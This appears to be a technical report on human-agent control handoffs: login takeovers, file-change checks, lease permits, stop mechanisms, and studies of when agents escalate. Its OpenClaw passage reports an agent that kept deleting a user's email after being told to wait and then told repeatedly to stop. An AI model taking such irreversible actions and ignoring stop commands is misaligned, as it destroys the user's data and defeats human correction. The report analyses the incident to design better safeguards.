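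CHAP's handoffs resemble the spoken exchange between pilots. One participant proposes to hand over certain tasks, and the coordinator reassigns them only after the other accepts. In one example, the lead of a support team's Asia-Pacific shift hands three tickets to the European shift at 3 a.m. In an attached note, the lead warns the next shift not to approve one ticket's draft reply as it stands, because it quotes an outdated shipping policy.

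A company can choose a rule for decisions by several people, such as any one approval, unanimous approval, a quorum or a weighted vote with a veto. This is more flexible than always accepting the first answer. But if a network failure separates two coordinators of the same workspace, each may accept a different answer as the first. CHAP can detect afterwards that the two logs differ, but people must resolve the conflict, and the agent may already have sent money by then.

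Shahid and colleagues call version 0.2 a public draft, suitable for experiments and early pilots. They have published two working implementations, in TypeScript and Python, that pass the same tests. Their next steps include an independent implementation and trials in real workplaces. Their examples illustrate how CHAP would work but aren't evidence that it reduces mistakes. Still, the ideas are sensible, and a company could adopt most of them without adopting the protocol.

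### When silence can count as an answer

An agent can reasonably act on a default when no one answers if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. Suppose an agent sends 100 requests, helpers answer 70 before the deadline, and they would refuse 5% of all requests. If the same rate applies to the 30 unanswered requests, helpers would refuse 1.5 of them on average and approve 28.5.

| Action | Cost of a wrong "yes" | Cost of a needless delay | Total if silence means yes | Total if silence means no |
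|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | £900 | £10 | £1,350 | £285 |
| Booking a meeting room | £5 | £10 | £7.50 | £285 |

With these invented figures, the agent should treat silence as a no for the invoices and a yes for the meeting rooms. People may have refused more than 5% of the unanswered requests had they replied, because they tend to put off the doubtful ones. That strengthens the case for treating silence as a no whenever a wrong yes is expensive.

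The calculation suits questions about facts or preferences better than questions about permission. If a company requires a manager's approval for payments above £500, treating silence as approval suspends the rule whenever the manager is busy. But the company can decide in advance that refunds under £20 may go ahead after an hour without an objection. The company has then already given permission, and the agent doesn't have to guess what the silence means.

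An agent must treat silence as a refusal when it cannot undo the action, such as deleting records, sending confidential files or paying a new supplier. It can't tell whether the helper objected, was asleep or never received the message. MCP's forms handle this well because somebody has to submit them, even if suggested values are already filled in. Körbächer similarly recommends that when a program cannot display the question at all, the service refuse a destructive action instead of using an unsafe fallback.

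The agent should not be allowed to choose both the deadline and the default. In CHAP's parental leave example, the chatbot's message contains both. An agent under pressure to finish its task could ask at 3 a.m., allow ten minutes and set the default to "approve". The company should fix the defaults for each kind of action, and deadlines should count only the hours when somebody is on duty.

"No" can also do harm when something has to happen by a deadline. If the insurance agent is waiting for approval to renew a policy that ends at midnight, doing nothing leaves the company without cover. The agent should ask days earlier and try a second person if the first does not reply. It could also ask for advance permission to extend the old policy by a month, a small step that gives the company time to decide.

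Whatever the default, the log should record "no answer, default used" and never "approved". Otherwise an auditor will believe a person checked the payment, and the company won't notice that nobody is reading the questions.

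## Agents and people working in the same browser, inbox or files

When a person and an agent share a browser window, an inbox or a folder of files, the person can change the agent's work as well as approve actions such as payments. If the person changes something while the agent is still running, the agent may click, write or delete based on an outdated page or file.

### Taking over a browser to log in

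OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent saw web pages through screenshots and interacted with the pages by clicking, scrolling and typing. OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Users could also take over at any time.

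ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, handled logins in much the same way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes these steps:

1. The agent reaches a login page, pauses and asks the user to take over.
2. The user takes control of the remote browser, and the agent stops taking screenshots.
3. The user logs in and returns control.
4. The agent tries to continue from where it was. If that fails, it may have to set up the run again or ask for another takeover.

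Stopping the screenshots keeps the password from the agent, but it also hides everything else the user does. Suppose an agent is ordering groceries and asks the user to log in. The user logs in, notices six cartons of milk in the basket, changes the number to two and opens the checkout page. The agent's last screenshot still shows the login page, so if the agent clicked where the "Log in" button was, it might hit "Place order".

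The agent therefore has to take a new screenshot first and base its next step on that page instead of its earlier plan. But a screenshot shows only the current page. If the user had placed the order and gone back to the shop's home page, the order would look as if nobody had started it, and the agent could buy the groceries twice. Before any purchase, the agent should check the order history or ask the user what they did.

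OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the new product's "cloud browser" could not sign in or pay at launch, and the task stopped if a website required either. OpenAI later added a sign-in form. According to Notebookcheck, the agent stops at a login page and shows the form, and the user types the username, password and any two-factor code. Before the form appears, a separate model checks whether the page looks like phishing. The details go straight to the remote browser, so the agent's model never receives them.

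For an ordinary login, the form seems better than a full takeover. The user supplies a password without steering the browser, so little else happens that the agent doesn't see. The agent still has to check the page again, because a successful login usually opens a different one. Notebookcheck points out that the browser also stays logged in, so hiding the password does not limit what the agent can do in the account afterwards.

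Some websites still require a takeover. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that a CAPTCHA needed manual help, and that the browser sometimes asked for a takeover when the interface had frozen or the login panel did not appear. An agent in this position should stay paused because nobody has accepted control. OpenAI lists a fault in which the final screenshot is blank even though the task succeeded, and it tells users to check the website before retrying. Retrying a successful booking, for example, could create a second one.

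### Planning and interrupting in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that lets the user step in at any point. A lead agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files, and it treats the user as another member of the team.

Before any work starts, the orchestrator asks the user about anything unclear and writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user must accept. If the task is to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, the agent might plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger can correct the plan before the agent starts.

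While the agents work, the user can pause them or take control at once by clicking in the shared browser. A notice then confirms who is in control and prompts the user to tell the agent about any changes. The user's account is useful alongside a new screenshot because the user may have done something the current page does not show. If the plan stops working, the orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to accept it.

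Magentic-UI also asks for approval before risky actions. Its developers sort the actions into three groups in advance:

| Group | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The agent goes ahead |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve |
| Possibly irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether the user must approve |

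The fixed groups are a good safeguard because they don't depend on the agent's judgement at the time. The third group is weaker, since a click can do anything from opening a menu to placing an order, and the model may misjudge what a particular click will do.

To measure how much a person's help improves results, Mozannar and colleagues tested agents with two simulated users, language models standing in for a person. They ran 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, files and code. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. The other also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each task.

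| Simulated user | Tasks solved | How often the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | In 4.3% of tasks, 1.7 times each on average |
| Same model with a written plan | 51.9% | In 10% of tasks, 1.1 times each on average |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light help can improve an agent's results considerably. But the simulated user also gave feedback on the agent's plans and supplied an answer whenever the agent produced none. The simulated user with the written plans supplied an answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29. Its help raised the number of solved tasks by about 35, from 49 to 84, so much of the gain could have come from the user answering instead of the agent. The written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers had told the simulated user not to reveal it, but the user did so in up to 6% of the tasks that the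 agent answered itself.

They describe the gains as a lower bound on the value of human help, because a real person can step in at any time. That seems too optimistic, since a real person may be away, misunderstand the question or give a wrong answer. The tests also date from spring 2025, and current models would solve many more of these tasks alone.

The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. They gave the system a good usability score of about 75 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use it often. Half thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping basket, but several wanted to approve payments.

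Working together was harder once the agents had started. Most participants tried to change the plan during a task, but the agents did not always follow their changes. Some who left a task and came back struggled to tell what had happened. One noticed that the aquarium prices did not come from the official website and decided to trust them anyway. So people may let a mistake through even when they can step in.

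### Checking that a file has not changed

Programmers and coding agents often edit the same files at the same time. A lock lets only one of them edit a file at a time, so they can't overwrite each other's work. Optimistic concurrency control lets them all edit freely, but checks just before each write whether the file has changed since the writer last read it. If it has, the system refuses the write until the writer has read the new version. This check would have saved the restaurant booking, because the system would have refused Ben's change of time once Anna had changed the number of guests.

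The better method depends on how often people and agents collide. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to prepare a change, and there is a 5% chance that a programmer changes the file in that time. A lock could keep the programmer out for 20 minutes every time. With the check, the agent has to start again about once in 20 attempts, which costs it about one extra minute on average. If *p* is the chance of a collision, the average number of attempts is

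1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

At 80%, the agent would need five attempts, or 100 minutes, and a lock would be better.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a check of this kind. Its editing tool replaces one exact piece of text with another. According to Claude Code's *Tools reference*, versions before 2.1.208 refused any edit to a file that had changed since the agent last read it. Newer versions allow the edit if the old text still appears exactly as expected, it is clear which occurrence to replace, and Claude Code can read the file without asking for permission. Otherwise the agent has to read the file again. After editing a changed file, the tool reports to the agent that the file contains other changes.

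The relaxed rule avoids many pointless refusals, for example when another program has only tidied the file's spacing. But it can miss changes that affect the meaning of the text. Suppose a settings file contains these two lines:

- retries = 1
- timeout = 30

The agent reads the file and decides to raise the timeout from 30 to 300 seconds, so that the program waits up to five minutes. Meanwhile, a programmer raises the number of tries from 1 to 10. The timeout line is still as the agent read it, so the edit goes ahead, and the program can now wait up to 50 minutes. The old rule would have made the agent reread the file before editing it. Under the new rule, the agent doesn't learn of the programmer's change until after it has edited the file.

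If a person has to approve an agent's edit, the agent needs to check the file before the person sees the edit and again after they approve it. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an analysis of Claude Code's program, describes both checks. The first saves the user from reviewing an edit that is bound to fail, and the second protects the file if it changes during the review. A comment in the program warns developers not to add anything that could cause a wait between the second check and the write, because another program could change the file in that gap.

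Claude Code uses its editing tool for partial changes, but it has less protection when it replaces a whole file, because there is no old text to match. Since version 2.1.228, newer models may overwrite a file they have not read in the current session if they could read it without asking permission. This change is more worrying than the relaxed editing rule, because an agent that has never seen a file cannot know whose work it is deleting.

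Claude Code can also work in a separate copy of a project (a worktree), so that it and the programmer cannot disturb each other. Somebody has to merge the two copies later, though, and the merge tools also compare text, so they could combine 10 tries with a 300-second timeout without reporting a problem.

### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

An agent can also do damage when nobody else has changed anything. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, could not stop an agent from deleting email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people can control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the messages.

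Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Yue said the agent lost the original instruction in the process.

At 6 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything" and, at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from a phone and ran to the computer, a Mac mini. The deletions ended only when Yue killed all the processes on the computer, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety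 Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reports that Yue later called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Compaction is a plausible explanation for the deletions, since the same instruction had worked on the small inbox. The restriction was weak because it existed only in the conversation. If the software had required approval for every deletion, as Magentic-UI does for uploads, the agent would still have needed approval after losing the instruction. IBTimes UK adds that the agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but that promise was also only in the conversation, so another compaction could have removed it.

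### Stopping between steps and stopping at once

The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after four messages. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which describes a later version of the software, shows how a message can arrive without stopping anything. OpenClaw allows only one run at a time in each conversation, so it needs a rule for messages that arrive during a run:

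| Setting | What happens to a new message |
|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | The model receives it once the current commands have finished |
| Followup | It waits until the whole run has ended |
| Collect | It waits until the run has ended, then reaches the model together with other waiting messages |
| Interrupt | OpenClaw aborts the run and starts on the newest message |

The user can also abort the run by sending "/stop". Yue's account does not show which setting was active, or whether the February version worked the same way.

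The difference can be large. Suppose an agent plans to run five commands in a row, each deleting 300 emails at five a second. The user sends "stop" ten seconds into the first command, when the agent has deleted 50 emails.

| How the system handles "stop" | Emails deleted in total |
|---|---|
| The message waits for the run to end | 1,500 |
| The model reads it after the current command and obeys | 300 |
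| The system halts the process within one second | At most 55 |

The middle row also depends on the model obeying the message. The model has to interpret "stop" like any other text, and it may take the word to refer to something else or finish tidying up first. Halting the process works regardless of how the model would have responded.

When a user stops a whole OpenClaw session, the software cancels the waiting messages before it aborts the active run. Otherwise, the next waiting message could start a new run just after the old one ended.

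OpenClaw changed its stop phrases in a release whose number suggests it came out the day after Yue's post. Sending "Stop openclaw" or "do not do that" now aborts a run. This is an improvement, but people in a hurry will not remember a list of approved phrases. The phrase also has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might still go to the model as ordinary text.

A stop button separate from the message controls is safer. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a coding agent that lets the user leave a message in the queue, press "Steer now" to move it into the current work, or press "Stop" to interrupt that work. The stop button should also work from wherever the user gives instructions. Yue, for example, could start the agent from a phone but had to get to the computer to stop it.

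Halting a process, like pausing one, can leave a task half done, so the software should record each completed action outside the agent's conversation. A person can then use the record to finish the task or reverse it. Halting also does not stop requests the agent has already sent. If the agent has asked a mail service to delete 10,000 emails in one request, the service may keep deleting them after the agent has stopped.

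### Leases and numbered permits

A person can reliably take control from an agent only if the mail service, database or browser rejects the agent's commands. A lease gives one party exclusive control for a limited time and expires unless the holder renews it. If an agent crashes while holding a 30-second lease, a person waits at most 30 seconds to take over. Without a time limit, the crashed agent could keep everyone else out indefinitely.

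Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking* why a lease alone is not enough. A program can freeze while it holds a lease, perhaps because its computer is freeing up memory, and such pauses have sometimes lasted minutes. When the program resumes, it may not notice that the lease has lapsed. Checking the lease just before writing does not solve this, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay a command sent before the lease lapsed. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software company GitHub in which messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

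His remedy is to number the permits. Every time the system grants control, it issues a permit with a higher number than the last, and every command carries the number of its sender's permit. If *m* is the highest number that the database has registered, it accepts a command with number *n* only if

*n* ≥ *m*.

In this example, which uses Kleppmann's numbers, an agent and an employee called Priya both want to change a price:

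| Time | Event | Highest number registered |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent receives permit 33 for 30 seconds | 33 |
| 10:00:10 | The agent reads the price, £38, and decides to change it to £40, but its computer freezes | 33 |
| 10:00:30 | The agent's lease lapses | 33 |
| 10:00:35 | Priya receives permit 34 | 34 |
| 10:00:50 | Priya changes the price to £45 | 34 |
| 10:01:10 | The agent's computer recovers and sends "£40" with permit 33 | 34 |
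| 10:01:10 | The database refuses the command, because 33 is lower than 34 | 34 |

The database keeps the price at £45, even though the agent still treats itself as in control. It does so regardless of why the agent was late or whether the agent's clock is right.

The database must register permit 34 when Priya receives it. In Kleppmann's version, the database registers a new number only when the first write carrying it arrives, so it would have accepted the agent's command at 10:00:40, before Priya had saved anything. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between computers, describes a safer order in which each new holder starts by sending its number to the outside service.

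After the refusal, the agent could request permit 35 once Priya has finished. But if it then sent "£40" again, the database would accept it and overwrite Priya's change. A permit only establishes who may write, so the agent also has to read the latest price before writing, just as Claude Code has to reread a file when the old text no longer matches.

Numbered permits also let a person take over without waiting for the lease to lapse. The system can issue permit 34 to Priya immediately, because the database will reject anything the agent sends with 33. The agent doesn't have to cooperate, receive a message or be running. This is more reliable than the spoken exchange between pilots, which depends on the person at the controls letting go.

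The numbers must keep rising even if the computer that issues them crashes. A single counter stops working when its computer does, and copies on several computers can end up with different values. Kleppmann wrote his article partly to criticise Redlock, a locking method for the database Redis that produces no such numbers. Redlock's creator replied, and Kleppmann thought the reply made some good points but kept his conclusion. He accepts that simple locks are good enough when a failure would only waste a little work. If two agents summarise the same web page, it costs a few pence, so numbered permits would not be worth the trouble.

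Most websites and mail services do not check permits like these, but a remote browser could, because every click by the agent or the user passes through it. When the user takes over, the browser would issue a higher number and discard any click from the agent that had not yet reached the page. For an inbox, the nearest equivalent is to withdraw access to the account, so that the mail service refuses the agent's next request. A remotely driven car could also use the numbers to discard a late steering command from the previous driver, but it would need a safe way to stop if a lease lapsed while nobody else was ready to drive.

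### What a new permit cannot undo

Issuing a higher-numbered permit affects only commands that have not yet taken effect. If the agent emailed a customer while it held permit 33, giving Priya permit 34 does not unsend the email. A higher number also would not correct a mistake by the current holder. Yue's agent controlled the inbox while it was deleting emails, so the service would have accepted its commands until somebody took control away.

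For actions like these, a delay can give a person time to step in. Suppose an agent sends ten emails a minute, and Priya needs three minutes to notice a mistake and take over. Without a delay, 30 customers will have received the wrong message by then. If every email waits in an outbox for five minutes, none will have been sent. But the outbox has to check the permit when it sends each email, not just when the agent hands it over. Otherwise it will accept all 30 under permit 33 and send them after Priya has taken control.

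## Tests of whether language-model agents ask for help at the right time

Taking control from an agent can limit the damage from a mistake, but it is better if the agent asks for help before making the mistake. Researchers have proposed several rules for when a language-model agent should ask, and have tested how well models judge this.

### Comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of asking

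DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare two costs. If the agent acts and is wrong, somebody pays an error cost *E*. If it escalates, somebody pays a labour cost *L* for the helper's time. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is right. The agent should escalate when

(1 − *p*) × *E* > *L*,

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *L* ÷ *E*.

Suppose a wrong refund costs a shop £100 and asking an employee costs £5. The agent should then act alone only if it is more than 95% sure the refund is right. At 90%, acting alone would cost £10 on average, so the agent should ask, but at 98% it would cost only £2, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

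The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. An agent that is overconfident by ten percentage points will act when it is 95% sure but has only an 85% chance of being right. Its mistakes then cost an average of £15 per action, three times the price of a question. An underconfident agent also wastes money, by asking questions it could have answered itself.

### How eight models applied the rule

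DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on decisions with a recorded outcome. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth set of decisions, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as an extra check. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

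Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers could then estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
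| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. A model's size did not predict its threshold. Since these prompts stated no costs, none of the thresholds is wrong in itself, but a company that replaced one model with another could get far more or far fewer questions.

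The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint about accuracy and measuring how often the model escalated. They took the estimate to be the accuracy at which the same model had escalated equally often with the hint. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect, because a model may escalate for reasons other than a low estimate of its accuracy.

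The researchers then tried to improve the decisions. They treated an error as four times as bad as a question, so a model should act alone only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

| Change | Correct choices, Qwen3.5-9B | Correct choices, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The prompt states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The model reasons for longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

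Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected cost. The model then chose correctly at least 98% of the time, including on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

That result is less impressive because the hint supplies the hardest part of the calculation. Without the hint, the trained model made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time across a range of penalties, but only 48–68% of the time when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a question. It had learned to do the arithmetic but not to judge its own accuracy. A company that uses such an agent should measure how often the agent is right on each kind of task and put that figure in the prompt.

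### Adding the wait and the helper's mistakes

The rule omits the downside of waiting and assumes that the helper is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the recorded human preference as the correct answer, so escalating can't produce an error.

The following extension is this report's own. Let *W* be the cost of waiting for an answer and *r* the probability that the answer is wrong. Asking now costs *L* + *W* + *r* × *E*, so the agent should ask when

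*p* < 1 − *r* − (*L* + *W*) ÷ *E*.

The table applies this to an error cost of 100.

| Situation | Helper's time | Waiting | Helper's error rate | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 5 | 0 | 0% | 95% |
| Short wait, careful helper | 5 | 3 | 2% | 90% |
| Short wait, distracted helper | 5 | 3 | 20% | 72% |
| Long wait, careful helper | 5 | 30 | 2% | 63% |

A long wait is a good reason to act alone only if a mistake would do fairly little harm. If the error cost in the last row were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 97.6%, and nearly all of the remaining gap to 100% would come from the helper's error rate. An agent that will follow the answer blindly should not ask a helper who is more likely to be wrong than it is, even if asking takes almost no time or effort. It can still learn from a poor helper if it weighs the answer against its own evidence. The formula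 leaves out a third choice, staying safely stopped, which may be better than either acting or relying on a doubtful answer.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives essentially the same threshold for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. In a test on 257 programming tasks, the larger model failed 19% of all tasks but 44% of those that the smaller one had failed. A helper's average error rate therefore underestimates *r*, because agents mostly ask about hard cases. Two models from the same family probably share more weaknesses than a model and a person do, but some cases, such as a half-hidden traffic light, are hard for anyone.

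### One person shared by several agents

How much harm waiting does also depends on who else is asking for help, as it did for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several software agents that rely on the same person for help, such as a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase.

In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. It can search old records for it or ask the manager, and it may have other work that doesn't depend on the answer. Time is divided into equal periods, and in each one an agent can either search or work. The manager is available in randomly chosen periods and answers at most one question in each. The model assigns a penalty to every delay, search, notification and answer. Answers and successful searches always provide the correct information,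 and agents never act on a guess.

A failed search makes it less likely that the information is in the records at all. If it is there with probability *p*, and each search would then find it with probability *α*, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance falls quickly:

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds |
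|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 4.3% |
| 5 | 2.2% |

An agent with no other work needs two limits on failed searches, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching while it waits for an answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an answer, 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for a search, and the manager is available half the time. Once the agent has asked, a successful search avoids the penalties for the answer and for an average wait of two periods, 3 in total. Another search is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 3.3%, so the agent stops after five failures.

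When the agent should ask for help depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager with a notification. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while it waits. At 8, it asks after three failures. At 60, it asks only after six failures, by which time an agent that had already asked would have stopped searching.

One might expect an agent with other work to put off its question, but the work can make it ask sooner. Suppose the information is in the records with a probability of one half, a single search would certainly find it there, and a notification costs 1. The other costs stay the same. The model then gives these average total costs:

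| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

A search takes a period the agent could have spent on its other work, whereas the manager can answer while the agent works. If the manager is busy, the agent searches anyway and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The saving of 0.05 is tiny, and the order reverses only over a fairly narrow range of probabilities. But when Wang, Liu and Wang allowed repeated searches, an extra period of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. So Koopman's warning against judging robotaxis by how rarely they ask also applies to software agents, though for a different reason.

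With several agents, the manager must also choose which question to answer first, and no score based on each task alone can always give the right order. In one example, task A is urgent but the information it needs is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and the information it needs probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the manager free for the third task.

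Calculating the best schedule for many tasks takes too long, so the researchers propose an approximation. It calculates the exact cost of each task alone and of each pair sharing the manager, then uses the differences to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible schedule. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task first, and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking. With wrong estimates of how often searches succeed or the manager is free, its cost could be up to 10% higher than that of the best schedule.

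The researchers also had a recent OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks with a scripted manager. It chose the right supplier all 640 times. When searches were costly and the manager was available a quarter of the time, their scheduling method cost 11% less on average than one that ignored the delays agents cause each other. The saving was averaged over only ten groups of tasks and varied widely between them. The scheduling method decided when each agent asked, so the experiment supports coordinating questions centrally but doesn't test the model's own judgement about when to ask.

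### Asking when several actions remain plausible

All these calculations need probabilities that somebody has to estimate. A method from robotics avoids trusting a language model's confidence by comparing it with labelled examples. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, call their system KnowNo. In their main example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. KnowNo works like this:

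1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The software keeps every option that scores above a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

The designers set the cut-off with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose they want to keep the right option in at least 90% of cases. They collect 99 example situations, label the right step in each and record the score the model gave it. They use the tenth-lowest score, say 0.2, as the cut-off. If a new situation comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it falls below the cut-off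 in about 10% of cases.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both pass the cut-off and the robot asks for help. With scores of 0.85 and 0.10, the robot would go ahead with the plastic bowl.

The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because a worse model gets a cut-off that lets more options through. In the kitchen tasks, the researchers' usual model needed help 67% of the time. GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, still reached the target success rate but needed help 86% of the time. For tasks with several steps, the designers calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score that any correct step received.

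In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it had only partly learned. The target was to plan 75% of the tasks correctly. KnowNo planned 76% correctly and completed 74%, compared with 38% completed without help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials, so it worked with very little independence. A simpler method of choosing which options to keep had similar success but asked for help in every trial.

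The guarantee covers only the average case, so a robot that is right 90% of the time could make all its mistakes with metal bowls. A designer who cares how serious an error is would need a stricter target for dangerous actions. The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the examples, that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out its plan, and that the person answers faithfully. Ren and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and suggest including human error in the calibration.

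Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune the planning model so that a single option passes the cut-off more often. Its hardware tests included tasks and surroundings that differed from those used in training and calibration. Good results in those conditions are encouraging, but the statistical guarantee does not cover them.

### Asking after repeated failure

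An agent can also ask for help when its attempts keep failing, which requires no confidence score. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) tried this with an agent that had to make objects such as a stone pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. The agent might fail because it doesn't know that mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, or because it wanders on the surface instead of digging down.

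The agent counts a failure whenever part of a task takes too many steps, and it asks an expert for help after more than three consecutive failures. This trigger is a fixed rule. The researchers used training only for the conversation that follows, in which a second language model questions the expert, asks for missing details and turns the answers into a plan.

Ten people with Minecraft experience acted as the experts, each for one trial of all 15 tasks. Every version of the agent completed all the easy tasks.

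| Version | Medium tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Expert's time on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 10% | – |
| The expert reads the agent's log and gives advice | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| The larger trained model questions the expert | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

Most of the gain on hard tasks came from having an expert, but the trained conversation raised success further and cut the expert's time by about three quarters. Good questions seem to save people from reading a long log to work out what went wrong.

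The right number of failures to allow before the agent asks for help depends on the task. For the stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, success fell sharply because the agent got into situations it couldn't recover from. For a wooden sword, a limit of five still gave perfect results.

Asking for help after three failed attempts suits a game, where a failed attempt usually only wastes time. It does not help an agent that pays the wrong supplier and receives a confirmation, because the agent sees no sign of failure. It is also unsafe for a robotaxi passing a school bus, because a single failed attempt could injure someone.

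### Noticing that something is missing

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents notice such problems. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or made vague. One task might ask for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated helper, which supplies a missing detail only if the question targets it.

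In the table, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. "Gaps found" is the share of missing details that the agent asked about.

| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, had to ask | Gaps found | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
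| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The models could do most of the work but often guessed instead of asking. The success rates somewhat overstate this problem, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 41% of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but it is still low.

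Many of the questions were also poor. Only 26% to 57% of the questions targeted a registered gap, depending on the model and the type of task, though some of the others may have been sensible questions that the benchmark's designers had not anticipated.

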